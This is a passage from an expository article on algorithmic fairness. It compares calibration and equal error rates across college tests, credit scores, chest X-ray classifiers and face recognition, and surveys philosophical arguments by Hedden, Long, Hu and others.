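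An invented example shows how the two rules conflict. Suppose test scores and later grades are both normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.5 within each of two groups. The lower-scoring group averages one standard deviation less on the test and half a standard deviation less in grades. A student counts as suitable, and so as a positive, if their grades reach the higher-scoring group's average. The college admits everyone whose test score reaches that group's average.

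| | Higher group | Lower group, same cut-off | Lower group, Thorndike's cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable | 50% | 31% | 31% |
| Admitted | 50% | 16% | 31% |
| Of suitable students, refused | 33% | 68% | 47% |
| Of admitted students, suitable | 67% | 61% | 53% |

With one cut-off for everybody, the test satisfies Cleary's rule, because students with the same score earn the same grades on average. It fails Thorndike's, because the college admits only about half as many students from the lower group as are suitable. The other two rows contain a reversal. The college refuses twice as large a share of suitable students from the lower group as from the other group, yet the students it admits from the lower group are slightly less likely to be suitable. Thorndike's remedy, a cut-off half a standard deviation lower for the lower group, narrows the gap in refusals but widens the gap in suitability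 among admitted students.

In 1971, Richard Darlington expressed Cleary's and Thorndike's rules in the same notation. C is group membership, X is the test score, Y is later performance, and r is the correlation between any two of these. Cleary's rule requires r(CX) = r(CY) ÷ r(XY), and Thorndike's requires r(CX) = r(CY). Both can hold only if the test predicts performance perfectly or the groups do not differ in performance. These exceptions closely resemble the ones that Kleinberg and colleagues found for risk scores 45 years later.

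The testing profession came to accept Cleary's rule. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, adopted it in a study of tests for air traffic controllers, citing a "reasonable professional consensus" and the published standards for testing. This consensus settled what counts as a biased prediction but left open how to choose among candidates. In a later report on college grades, ACT distinguishes errors in predicting grades from errors that understate or overstate a group's qualifications in selection.

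Most later research on the SAT and similar tests has found prediction errors in the opposite direction to the one critics expected. In a 2001 review for the College Board, *Differential Validity, Differential Prediction, and College Admission Testing*, John Young found that Black and Hispanic students on average earned lower first-year grades than their scores and school records predicted, while women earned higher ones. By Cleary's rule, such predictions favor Black and Hispanic students, but by Thorndike's rule the test can still disadvantage them. In the example, the test predicts a grade gap of 0.5 standard deviations. If the real gap were 0.7, the test would over-predict the lower group's grades, but the college would admit only 16 per cent of that group even though 24 per cent were suitable.

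Women tend to be disadvantaged under both rules, so there is usually no reversal. If women score no higher than men but earn better grades, the test under-predicts their grades, and a common cut-off admits fewer of them than their later success would justify.

Part of the over-prediction by race may come from noise in the test. A high score is partly luck, so a candidate's real ability tends to lie between her score and her group's average. If two candidates have the same score, the one from the lower-scoring group will therefore tend to earn slightly lower grades, even if the test has measurement invariance in the sense of Borsboom and colleagues. The high school a student attended may also matter. Among New York City public school graduates of 2011 who went on to the City University of New York, race made no difference to prediction errors within a high school after controlling for school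 characteristics, but over-prediction was greater for graduates of schools with more Black and Hispanic students.

### Credit scores

US law generally forbids lenders to record an applicant's race, except for mortgages, so researchers long lacked the data to compare errors by race. The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007), which Congress had ordered, compared the June 2003 credit scores of 301,536 anonymous people with their payments over the next 18 months. Federal Reserve staff obtained data on their race from the Social Security Administration.

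Federal Reserve staff ranked people's credit scores from 1 to 100. White people averaged 54.0 and Black people 25.6, and 52.6 per cent of Black people were in the lowest fifth of scores, against 16.3 per cent of White people. Yet Black borrowers fell seriously behind on payments more often than other people with similar scores. Differences in interest rates and loan terms explained almost none of this. The staff then built their own scoring model and re-estimated it on White borrowers alone. Each group's average score hardly changed, which suggests that the model's variables were not merely proxies for race.

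*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) examined refusals in the same data, so a positive is now someone who does not default. At a score of 620, a common cut-off for prime loans, 18 per cent of people defaulted on some account. If a lender applied that cut-off to everyone, Black non-defaulters would be much less likely to qualify than White or Asian non-defaulters. The score was also less accurate for minority groups, so base rates were not the only cause of this gap. A lender could approve the same share of non-defaulters in each group by using different cut-offs, but it would then earn 92.8 per cent of the maximum profit, compared with 99.3 per cent under a single cut-off.

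The predictive measures show the opposite pattern. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) reanalysed these data using a looser rule, which accepts anyone more likely than not to repay, given their score and race. Of those accepted, 91 per cent of White and 79 per cent of Black people repaid. Of those refused, 20 per cent of White and 13 per cent of Black people would have repaid. On these figures alone, the rule appears stricter with White applicants.

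Newer and much larger data show the same conflict as the 2003 scores. In *Credit Access in the United States*, Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026) linked credit files to census and tax records for more than 25 million people and studied VantageScore 4.0, a widely used credit score that runs from 300 to 850. Among people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, 61 per cent of Black people fell at least 90 days behind on some account in the next four years, compared with 52 per cent of Hispanic, 47 per cent of White and 39 per cent of Asian people. The score therefore understated Black borrowers' risk.

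Comparing people by whether they later fell behind gives the opposite impression. Among people who avoided any such delinquency, Black people had started the period with scores 75 points lower on average than White people. An earlier version of the study, *Credit Access in the United States* (2025), states that the tests of bias "yield results in opposite directions". The same reversal appears by class. At a score of 650, 54 per cent of people from the poorest fifth of families fell behind, against 43 per cent of those from the richest fifth. But among people who kept up their payments, those from the poorest fifth had started with lower scores than those from the richest.

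Black people default more often than White people with the same score, so the reversal in this case is not simply what a calibrated score would produce. Bakker and colleagues estimate that using race to correct the scores would widen the average difference between White and Black people's scores from 100 points to about 130. A given score would then correspond to the same default rate in both groups, but a fixed cut-off would exclude more Black people who would have repaid.

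The size of the gap depends on how researchers identify race. VantageScore's 2022 study found almost no gap, but it inferred race from the racial make-up of each ZIP code. Bakker and colleagues reproduced that result and found that the use of ZIP codes was the main cause. In an earlier Federal Reserve analysis, the difference in average scores between White and Black people fell from 28.4 points to 15.1 when staff used the racial make-up of the census block instead of each person's own race. The evidence on mortgages is less settled. Some researchers have found higher delinquency among Black borrowers with similar scores, but Blattner and Nelson found no such gap among mortgage applicants, perhaps because loan officers also use information outside the score.

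The results also depend on what counts as a "delinquency", which in these studies is often an overdue phone or utility bill. A lender deciding on a car loan may care little about that. In the 2003 data, the 18 per cent default rate at the 620 cut-off corresponded to only about a 2 per cent chance of default on an individual new loan. So the 61 and 47 per cent figures are not default rates for new loans, and the gap for a particular kind of loan may be larger or smaller.

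Most of the difference in scores comes from a large difference in base rates. By age 30, 73 per cent of Black people and 36 per cent of White people had been at least 90 days late on some account within the previous four years. Income differences explained at most 19 per cent of the gap in repayment between Black and White people, and adding wealth raised this to about a third. Thin or unreliable records also contribute to the difference in scores. Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, compared a standard score with a machine-learning model and found that the score misclassified many borrowers, especially those with low scores. Their model was more accurate for young, low-income and minority borrowers because it handled poor data better, and it raised those groups' standing. Better prediction can therefore reduce wrongful refusals without favoring anyone, which is consistent with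 Reich's model, but it can't remove a gap that comes from base rates.

### Chest X-rays

Medical imaging supplies the other kind of reversal, between missed cases and false alarms, both of which can harm the patient.

In *Underdiagnosis Bias of Artificial Intelligence Algorithms Applied to Chest Radiographs in Under-served Patient Populations*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained image classifiers on three large public collections of chest X-rays and on a combination of them. A patient with a disease was under-diagnosed if a classifier labelled the X-ray "no finding", meaning free of disease, and a healthy patient was over-diagnosed if it withheld that label. In the collection with the fullest patient records, under-diagnosis was more common among patients who were female, Black, Hispanic, under 20 or insured through Medicaid, the US programme for people on low incomes.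 It was more common still among patients who belonged to two of these groups, such as Hispanic women.

Over-diagnosis was generally less common in the groups with more under-diagnosis. The researchers took this as a sign that the classifiers seemed to lean towards calling these patients healthy and were not merely less accurate for them, since lower accuracy would tend to increase both errors.

That inference is weaker than it looks because, by Camp's theorem, a lower base rate can produce the same pair of gaps. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker raised a broader version of this objection in a 2022 reply, *Potential Sources of Dataset Bias Complicate Investigation of Underdiagnosis by Machine Learning Algorithms*. They pointed out that the original study had split each collection of images at random into training and test sets, so any bias in the collection would appear in both.

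Label errors make this worse. Software had extracted the diagnoses from radiologists' written reports, so mistakes by either the radiologists or the software could make the labels wrong. If radiologists had missed disease more often in one group, a classifier could learn to do the same, and the test would count those misses as correct. The measured gap could then be smaller than the real one. Without knowing how the collections were biased, nobody could tell from the error rates alone how much of the gap came from the classifier.

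Glocker, Jones and colleagues tried to separate the causes in *Algorithmic Encoding of Protected Characteristics in Chest X-ray Disease Detection Models* (2023) by resampling the test images to correct for differences between groups in patient make-up and in how common disease was. This removed only part of the gaps in error rates, so the objection was right about some of the pattern but not all of it.

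Later work has made it harder to attribute the remainder to the mix of patients. In *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI in Real-World Generalization* (2024), Yang, Zhang and colleagues found that classifiers whose internal features revealed more about a patient's demographic group tended to have larger gaps. Corrections could close the gaps on images like those in the training data, but often failed on images from other hospitals. In *Demographic Bias of Expert-Level Vision-Language Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2025), Yang and colleagues tested newer models that learn from images and written reports together. The models under-diagnosed marginalised groups more than board-certified radiologists did, and Black women most of all. Differences in how common disease is would not by themselves explain why the models under-diagnose these groups more than radiologists do. A hospital would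 still need to test a classifier on its own patients, using diagnoses that do not come from the same reports, to know which groups it under-diagnoses or over-diagnoses.

### Face recognition

A face recognition system scores how similar two photographs are and treats them as a match if the score reaches a threshold. A false match occurs when the system matches photographs of two different people, and a false non-match occurs when it fails to match two photographs of the same person. The positives are the pairs that actually show the same person.

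The best-known early evidence came from a 2019 study of 18.27 million images by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). MIT Technology Review reported that most systems produced more false matches for Asian and African-American faces than for White ones, sometimes 10 or even 100 times as many. NIST also found that several systems developed in China did not have high false match rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that the gaps depend on how developers train their systems, and perhaps on whose faces they use. Systems also differ widely in how often they miss a true match, from 0.12 to 50 per cent of searches against a mugshot database in later NIST tests cited by the campaign group EPIC.

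Newer British figures show both errors at several thresholds. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the Cognitec software that UK police used to search their national database. The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers and searched for them among about 180,000 police custody images, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and White women and men. In some searches the images included another photograph of the volunteer, and if the system did not return that photograph, it was a miss. In the rest the volunteer was absent, so anyone the system returned was a false match.

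| Threshold | Missed, Asian | Missed, White | False match, Asian | False match, White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 2.1% | 8.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 0.8% | 3.1% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 0.6% | 1.3% | 4.0% | 0.04% |
| 0.75 | 0.0% | 0.9% | 18.6% | 2.4% |
| 0.70 | 0.0% | 0.3% | 43.7% | 11.6% |

At thresholds from 0.70 to 0.85, Asian volunteers had more false matches and fewer misses than White volunteers. The laboratory tested the gap in misses for statistical significance only at 0.90 and the gap in false matches only at 0.80, and found both significant. Each half of the reversal therefore has good evidence, but at different thresholds.

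Base rates cannot explain this. The base rate here is the share of searches in which the person is in the database, and the laboratory fixed it by using the same volunteers in both kinds of search. Similarity scores, however, are higher for Asian faces, both when two photographs show the same person and when they show different people.

In the table, the figures for Asian volunteers at each threshold resemble those for White volunteers one row down, which gives a rough idea of the size of the shift. At 0.85 the system missed 0.8 per cent of Asian volunteers and falsely matched 0.2 per cent. At 0.80 it missed 1.3 per cent of White volunteers and falsely matched 0.04 per cent. If police set the threshold 0.05 higher for Asian faces, both error rates would be nearly equal for the two groups. With equal base rates, the predictive values would be close as well.

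When face recognition similarity scores are shifted between groups, adjusting for the shift can bring all the fairness measures closer together. A court can't do this if its groups reoffend at different rates. But to make the adjustment, police searching for an unknown person would first have to judge that person's ethnicity from the photograph. It would be simpler to retrain or replace the software so that a given similarity score meant the same for everyone.

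A single shift does not describe every group. At a threshold of 0.80, the system missed slightly fewer Black than White volunteers (0.8 against 1.3 per cent) but produced many more false matches for them (5.5 against 0.04 per cent). At 0.90 there were no false matches, but the system missed 13.1 per cent of Black volunteers, compared with 8.7 per cent of White ones. Black volunteers therefore faced a reversal at 0.80 and a plain disadvantage at 0.90. At 0.80 the false match rate was also much higher for Black women (9.9 per cent) than for Black men (0.4 per cent), though the system missed fewer of the women.

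The British government responded by changing the software. According to a news report reposted by the AI Incident Database, the Home Office said it had tested and bought a new algorithm with "no statistically significant" bias. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) identifies an algorithm from Idemia as the one intended for a new national matching service. Changing the software is the right kind of remedy for shifted scores, but the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the shift is gone. The old software's gaps in false matches were also not significant at a threshold of 0.85, and there were none at 0.90, yet large gaps appeared as soon as the threshold fell.

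In the British test, volunteers aged 12 to 20 had higher rates of both errors than those aged 42 to 76 at every threshold from 0.70 to 0.85. At 0.80, the system missed 2.1 per cent of the younger group and 0.7 per cent of the older group. It produced false matches in 3.3 per cent of searches for the younger group and 0.1 per cent for the older group. The gap in false matches is statistically significant. The gap in misses is less certain, because the laboratory tested the significance of differences in misses only at 0.90, where the differences between age groups could have been due to chance.

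Separate thresholds would not fix this. Even if police raised the threshold to 0.85 for the younger group and left it at 0.80 for the older, the system would still miss more of the younger people (4.4 against 0.7 per cent) and falsely match more of them (0.3 against 0.1 per cent). If these differences are real, the scores distinguish young faces less well, and the younger group needs a more accurate system, because changing the threshold would only reduce one kind of error by increasing the other.

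## The view that a score is fair if it means the same for every group

In the data on courts, college tests and credit, one group fares worse on error rates, while the predictive measures are nearly equal or favor that group. On one view, a score is fair if it means the same for every group, so that people with the same score have the same chance of the event. When base rates differ, such a score will produce unequal error rates, but on this view they result from that difference and wrong no one. Northpointe used a similar argument to defend COMPAS, and philosophers and computer scientists have since made it better.

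The view is easiest to appreciate from the judge's position. If six in ten people who score 7 reoffend, whatever their race, the judge can read a 7 the same way for everyone. If a 7 meant a 60 per cent chance of reoffending for one group and 40 per cent for another, she would have to consider a defendant's group to interpret his score, or misjudge some defendants. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the principle of treating like cases alike does not settle the COMPAS dispute, because people can be alike in risk or alike in what they later do. But the judge can compare defendants only by risk, because she does not yet know what they will do.

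### Coins in two rooms

The philosopher Brian Hedden tests criteria of fairness by asking which ones a plainly fair predictor violates. If a fair predictor can violate a criterion, fairness does not require that criterion. Real predictors are all controversial, so in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* he invents one that is plainly fair.

In Hedden's example, each person randomly receives a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and is then randomly assigned to room A or room B. The task is to predict whose coins will land heads, and those people are the positives. The predictor uses the labelled chance as its score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. It ignores the room, the label is not a stand-in for the room, and no other predictor could do better. Hedden concludes that the predictor is not unfair to anyone on the basis of their room.

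Suppose room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125, while room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads at exactly the labelled rates, each room has ten positives, so the base rates are equal.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of positives | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of negatives | 0.31 | 0.48 |
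| False positive rate | 3 of 10 = 30% | 4 of 10 = 40% |
| False negative rate | 1 of 10 = 10% | 4 of 10 = 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 9 of 12 = 75% | 6 of 10 = 60% |
| False omission rate | 1 of 8 = 12.5% | 4 of 10 = 40% |
| False positive rate ÷ false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
| Share of all predictions that are wrong | 4 of 20 = 20% | 8 of 20 = 40% |
| Share predicted positive | 12 of 20 = 60% | 10 of 20 = 50% |
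| Predicted positives ÷ actual positives | 1.2 | 1 |

Ten of the eleven criteria on Hedden's list require the two figures in one of these rows to be equal, and the predictor violates all ten. It always satisfies the eleventh, calibration within groups, because a coin labelled 0.75 has a 75 per cent chance of landing heads in either room. The figures differ because of infra-marginality, since room A's coins are mostly far from 0.5 and room B's are close to it. The example also counts against equal predictive values, the measure Northpointe relied on.

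Room B does worse on both error rates and both predictive measures, so this example is not a reversal. The same predictor would produce the same reversal as in the four-score court example if the coins in the two rooms had the same chances as the defendants there. Even then, nobody would have fared worse because of their room.

Hedden argues that even if prizes and penalties depended on the coin-toss predictions, the predictor still wouldn't treat anyone differently because of their room. This is his reply to the possible objection that a coin toss is too trivial to be unfair.

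Hedden's positive argument for calibration is much shorter. If the same score implied different chances in two groups, a reader would have to interpret it by group, which looks to Hedden like treating people differently because of their group. The only other point in calibration's favor is that his coin example cannot violate it, and surviving one counterexample does not prove that fairness requires it. He concludes that none of the criteria is necessary except *perhaps* calibration.

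Hedden also notes that calibration can conflict with another popular requirement, that a predictor ignore group membership. Suppose the coins have no labels, but every coin in room A has a 10 per cent chance of heads and every coin in room B a 30 per cent chance. A predictor must then use the room to produce a calibrated score. If he had to choose, Hedden would give up the requirement to ignore the group.

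### A complaint about a grade

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, asks what someone harmed by an error could complain about. In one example, a teacher grades papers from two sections of a course, and each paper deserves either an A or a B. The positives are the papers that deserve a B, so a false positive is a paper that deserves an A but gets a B. In both sections, 80 per cent of the teacher's Bs are correct.

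| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that deserve an A | 20 | 10 |
| Papers that deserve a B | 10 | 20 |
| Papers given a B | 10 | 20 |
| of which deserved an A | 2 | 4 |
| False positive rate | 2 of 20 = 10% | 4 of 10 = 40% |

Filbert, a student in section 2, deserved an A and got a B. He complains that students who deserved an A were four times as likely to get the wrong grade in section 2 as in section 1. Long replies that the teacher grades both sections in the same way, so Filbert would have got the same B in section 1, with the same 20 per cent chance that it was wrong, and has no reason to wish he had been there. Suppose instead that the teacher had been harsher with section 1 and given it 12 Bs, 3 of them undeserved. Section 1's false positive rate would be 15 per cent, still far below section 2's 40 per cent, but Filbert should prefer section 2.

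Long argues more generally that a higher false positive rate gives a group's members no reason to prefer belonging to another group. Without such a reason, they have no complaint about the procedure, and if nobody has a complaint, the procedure is not unfair.

In the grading example, 2 of the 20 papers given an A in section 1 deserved a B, compared with 4 of 10 in section 2, so an A was less reliable in section 2. The same false positive rates could arise in two ways. If the teacher ignored the sections, section 2's A papers must have been harder to tell from B papers. In that case Long is right, because the gap comes from the papers and not from the grading. But if the A papers in both sections were equally good, the teacher must have graded section 2 differently, and Filbert's complaint would be sound.

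Long also argues that equalising false positive rates helps the disadvantaged group in the COMPAS case only by coincidence. With a calibrated score, equalising the rates means raising the threshold for the group with the higher base rate or lowering it for the other group. For COMPAS, this would mean detaining fewer Black defendants, which many people would welcome. But if a county used the same scores to give money to people at high risk of rearrest, equal rates would require a higher threshold for Black people, and some would go without money that White people with the same risk received.

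He suspects that equal false positive rates seem fair because they resemble a fair lottery. If 150 people are fit for a caving trip that has 120 places, men and women should face the same 30 in 150 chance of being left out. The organisers can arrange this because they know who is fit, whereas a court does not know who is harmless.

### One threshold for equal risk

Corbett-Davies and Goel apply the same idea to decisions. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* they argue for estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible and then treating people with similar risk alike. Suppose detaining a defendant costs *c*, counting both money and hardship, and preventing a crime is worth *b*. If the defendant has a risk *r* of committing a crime, detention has an expected benefit of *rb*, so it does more good than harm when

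r > c/b.

If preventing a crime is worth twice the cost of a detention, the court should detain people whose risk is above 50 per cent, whatever their group. When these costs and benefits are the same for everyone, a lower threshold for one group means detaining some of its members at a net loss, and a higher one means releasing people it would be better to detain. Corbett-Davies and Goel add that most victims of violent crime know their attacker, so the costs and benefits of detention fall largely on the same community. The threshold that is best overall may then also be best for each community.

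Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated the effects of departing from this rule in Broward County. They built their own model of violent reoffending and considered a court that detains the riskiest 30 per cent of defendants. With a single threshold, the court would detain 40 per cent of Black and 18 per cent of White defendants. It would detain 32 per cent of Black and 14 per cent of White defendants who did not go on to commit a violent crime. If the court equalised these last two rates while detaining the same number of people, 14 per cent of those detained would be people the single threshold would have released. The people it released would commit an estimated 7 per cent more violent crime. These estimates are based on arrest records, which may not match the crimes committed.

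The threshold argument also gives a better reason to want calibration than Hedden does. Suppose, as Long does, that a score of 8 means an 80 per cent risk for White defendants but only 60 per cent for Black defendants. A court that detains everyone who scores 8 or more would detain Black defendants with a 60 per cent risk but release White defendants with the same risk. Taking a miscalibrated score at face value therefore has the same effect as openly setting a harsher threshold for one group.

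The same COMPAS score can mean different things for women and men. In Broward County, fewer than half of the women who scored 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60 per cent of the men. Women with a 7 reoffended about as often as men with a 5. Holding women and men to the same standard of risk would therefore mean taking sex into account. Wisconsin does this, and its Supreme Court approved the practice in 2016.

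The formula gives one threshold only if errors are equally harmful for everyone. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that detaining Black defendants may do more social harm than detaining White defendants, which could justify a higher threshold for detaining Black defendants. Long agrees but stresses that the justification would be the harm from errors, not the difference in base rates. This is a large concession, because the choice of threshold then depends on a judgment about harm that no calibrated score can supply. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman makes the related objection that calibration concerns what to believe about people, not how to act towards them.

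### Whose risk the score describes

Hertweck (2023), in *People are not coins*, summarises an objection that she and three colleagues make to the scope of Hedden's argument. They accept that the argument is correct, but think it applies only to predictions made from one person's own data. A coin's label describes that coin alone and can be checked by tossing it many times, whereas a defendant can't be released many times, so his risk score has to draw on the records of other people who resemble him. Equal error rates might still be necessary for fairness when predictions rest on data about many people, as nearly all machine learning predictions do.

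Hedden's paper already contains a partial answer. Suppose we take any calibrated predictor of real behavior, such as reoffending, and randomly assign the people it scores to two rooms. The error rates in the rooms may differ, but nobody fares worse because of their room. So a predictor's use of other people's records is not enough to make unequal error rates unfair.

But race, unlike a randomly assigned room, affects where people live, how they are treated and what their records contain. Hedden acknowledges this and replies that a single counterexample refutes a criterion meant to hold for all groups. That is true, but a defender of equal error rates can still make a narrower claim about groups with a history of unjust treatment. The room example does not refute that claim because its groups are formed by chance.

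In *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, Hu (2024) argues against the idea that calibrated scores mean the same for everyone. Each person belongs to many groups, and a score can be calibrated for some of those groups but not for others. In her example, everyone has a score of 8, and eight equally large groups have the following chances of the event.

| | Men aged 35 | Women aged 35 | Men aged 20 | Women aged 20 |
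|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 80% | 80% | 100% | 60% |
| White | 100% | 60% | 90% | 70% |

The average chance is 80 per cent for Black people, for White people and for each of the two ages, but it is 92.5 per cent for men and 67.5 per cent for women. Emily is White, female and 20. Her score of 8 means 80 per cent if one considers her as White or as a 20-year-old, 67.5 per cent as a woman, and 70 per cent if one combines all three facts. A person's probability depends on which group one compares her with, and statistics alone do not determine the right group. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Adding more groups cannot fully solve it because, unless a score is perfect, somebody could always define a group of the people it gets wrong, and the score would be miscalibrated for that group.

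COMPAS has the same feature. It is roughly calibrated by race but not by sex, so a judge cannot tell from calibration by race what risk a score of 7 indicates for a Black woman.

A defender could say that calibration is only a claim about averages. Hu answers that this is "cold comfort" to the person being scored. It matters little to Emily that an 8 is right on average for White people if it overstates her own risk. A defender could also try to identify the right group for each person, but anyone who could do this could look up each person's risk directly and would not need calibration.

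A more practical reply is to calibrate a score for many overlapping groups at once, which computer scientists call multicalibration. Roth and Tolbert argue in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* (2025) that when a system makes many predictions, statistical methods can keep the problem small, although they cannot determine any one person's probability. Hu accepts that multicalibration makes predictions more accurate, but does not accept that it makes scores mean the same for everyone.

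Hu's argument weakens the case for calibration as a guarantee of fairness more than the case for it as a check. Although calibration by race cannot show that Emily's score is right for her, the failure of calibration by sex does show that a court using these scores would hold women to a harsher standard on average, and that the court could correct this. Hu leaves open whether calibration has some other justification. She also argues that the same problem affects every attempt to infer fairness to individuals from statistics about groups, so her objection does not support equal error rates.

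### A hiring committee that nobody would call biased

In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen argues that people do not demand calibration when humans make the decisions. He imagines 500 men and 500 women applying for a job. Because of past discrimination, 180 of the men but only 20 of the women are qualified. A committee assesses every application without regard to sex and correctly classifies 90 per cent of the qualified applicants and 90 per cent of the unqualified ones.

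| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Judged qualified | 194 | 66 |
| of whom qualified | 162 | 18 |
| False positive rate | 32 of 320 = 10% | 48 of 480 = 10% |
| False negative rate | 18 of 180 = 10% | 2 of 20 = 10% |
| Positive predictive value | 84% | 27% |

Researchers often test employers for bias by sending out identical applications under men's and women's names. This committee would pass such a test, but its verdict of "qualified" is correct for 84 per cent of the men who receive it and 27 per cent of the women who do. The committee would have to judge women more harshly than men with identical applications to make the verdict mean the same for both, and most people would call that discrimination.

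If unequal meaning is not unfair in hiring, then either it is not unfair in court or the two cases differ in some way that matters. Lippert-Rasmussen considers several differences: the court uses an algorithm, punishment is a harm while a job is a benefit, and courts belong to the state. He finds none of them convincing. For instance, if a computer reached the same verdicts as the committee, it would be odd to call only the computer unfair. He concludes that miscalibration is not unfair when it merely reflects a difference in base rates. He does not conclude that judges should adjust risk scores by race, because other aims, such as preventing crime, also matter.

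If the committee gave scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts, any imperfect score that treated qualified men and women alike, and unqualified men and women alike, would also be miscalibrated, because the base rates differ. So it would not help a defender of calibration much to answer that Hedden never required equal predictive values for yes-or-no verdicts. Psychologists found the same conflict between a test that measures equally well in two groups and one that predicts equally well in both.

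Lippert-Rasmussen also argues that Long's reasoning counts against calibration. An unqualified man whom the committee rejected might complain that it approved a larger share of its women than of its men by mistake. But if he had been a woman, his chance of a mistaken approval would still have been 10 per cent, so he has no reason to wish he were one. This seems right, and it reveals a weakness in Long's test. When a procedure ignores group membership, nobody can gain by changing groups while everything else in their file stays the same, not even a woman whose risk is overstated by a score that ignores sex. Long says that people in her position can still wish for a more suitable threshold, but so can Filbert. The test therefore detects whether a procedure uses group membership and gives no reason to prefer calibration to equal error rates.

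The common-threshold rule also has an uncomfortable result here. Suppose the employer wants only applicants who are more likely than not to be qualified, and uses everything he knows, including sex. He would hire no women, because even those the committee approved have only a 27 per cent chance of being qualified. A defender of the rule can fairly reply that the employer should find out more about each applicant. If a second, independent assessment were just as accurate, 77 per cent of the women who passed both would be qualified, and he would hire them under the rule. But where better evidence is unavailable, an employer who follows the rule rejects qualified women because discrimination kept other women from qualifying.

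### A calibrated score that discriminates

A score can also be calibrated even if it leaves out useful information. A bank that wanted to refuse minority applicants could base its scores on neighborhood alone and ignore income and credit history. As long as majority and minority residents of the same neighborhood defaulted at similar rates, the scores would be calibrated. The bank could then apply one threshold to everybody and still refuse reliable minority borrowers because they lived in riskier areas. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare this to redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans by neighborhood. A careless designer could have the same effect by accident.

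Corbett-Davies and colleagues give an example from the courts. Suppose 20 per cent of both Black and White defendants reoffend, and the court detains anyone whose risk score is at least 30 per cent. An official who wants to release every White defendant uses prior arrests to give Black defendants scores of 10, 20 or 40 per cent, but gives every White defendant a score of 20 per cent. The scores are calibrated, since one in five people who score 20 per cent reoffends in either group. Yet the court detains the Black defendants who score 40 per cent and no White defendants.

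In this case the error rates would suggest a problem that calibration does not reveal. If 40 of every 100 Black defendants score 10, another 40 score 20 and the remaining 20 score 40, the court detains the 20 who score 40. Of the 80 harmless defendants, 12 are in that group, so the false positive rate is 15 per cent. The rate for White defendants is zero, even though the base rates are equal. There may be no problem, however, because Hedden's coins show that an honest score can also produce unequal error rates when base rates are equal. To tell whether the score is honest, someone would have to find out what information the official had but did not use.

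None of these writers thinks calibration is enough for fairness. For Corbett-Davies and Goel, a common threshold is fair if the risk estimates behind it are as accurate as possible, and calibration is largely incidental. Long says that people can object to a calibrated procedure if it exposes them to more error than necessary, or if someone chose it to make their group worse off. Hedden thinks fairness may also restrict how the predictor works internally. Northpointe went further than any of them if, as Lippert-Rasmussen reports, it treated calibration as necessary and sufficient.

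Hedden also does not claim that people should always use a fair score as it stands. He compares the problem to a congestion charge, which reduces traffic but costs poorer drivers a larger share of their income. A city would do better to keep the charge and cut taxes for people on low incomes than to drop it. Similarly, a state could keep an accurate risk score and deal with injustice through reparations, changes to criminal justice or different thresholds for different groups. If such remedies are out of reach and the score harms a disadvantaged group, he thinks there can be good reason to change the score or stop using it, even if it is fair.

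## The view that fairness depends on who bears the errors

On a rival view, fairness depends on how a procedure's errors fall on the people it judges. A harmless defendant in jail gains nothing from learning that a high score is equally reliable for every group. So a group's better predictive value does not make the procedure fair to members whom a court wrongly flagged or a lender wrongly refused.

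In Broward County, the share of flagged defendants who did not reoffend was slightly smaller among Black defendants than among White defendants. This small apparent advantage for Black defendants comes only from the larger proportion of reoffenders in the flagged group, and it did not help the 805 Black defendants who were flagged but did not reoffend. If police had arrested 500 more Black defendants who received high scores and went on to reoffend, the group's predictive value would have risen from 63 to 70 per cent, but the score would still have flagged the same 805 people.

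### The applicant and the customer

Suppose a company receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups. In the first group 500 applicants are good enough for the job, and in the second 200 are. The positives are the good applicants, so a false positive is someone who gets the job and fails at it.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Good applicants hired | 425 | 140 |
| Good applicants rejected | 75 | 60 |
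| Unsuitable applicants hired | 125 | 120 |
| Unsuitable applicants rejected | 375 | 680 |
| Of good applicants, rejected | 15% | 30% |
| Of those hired, unsuitable | 23% | 46% |

A customer finds that hires from the second group fail twice as often as hires from the first, and concludes that the company was lenient toward the second group. An applicant finds that the company rejects good people from the second group twice as often, and concludes the opposite. Both are right about the figures, but they would ask for opposite remedies. Raising the standard for the second group would reduce the failures but turn away even more of its good applicants.

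The customer's conclusion does not follow from the figures, which is probably the best argument for the applicant's side. The company hired 15 per cent of the second group's unsuitable applicants and 25 per cent of the first group's. Members of the second group were therefore less likely to be hired, whether or not they were suitable. Their group's hires fail more often because it had 800 unsuitable applicants instead of 500, so hiring even a small share of them meant hiring many unsuitable people.

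The same thing happens in medical screening. Suppose a test never misses a disease and gives a false alarm to 1 per cent of healthy people. About half of the positive results are false in a population where one person in 100 has the disease, but only about a fifth are false in a population where four in 100 have it. Nobody would call the test unfair to the first population.

The comparison with screening is limited, though. A blood test detects something already present in the patient, so its error rates can stay the same when the disease becomes more common. A risk score sorts people by how likely a future event is. When a group has more high-risk members, a given score can still correspond to the same probability of the event even though the error rates change. Much of the disagreement between the two views is about whether a court's or an employer's judgment is more like a blood test or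 a risk score.

### What to believe and what to do

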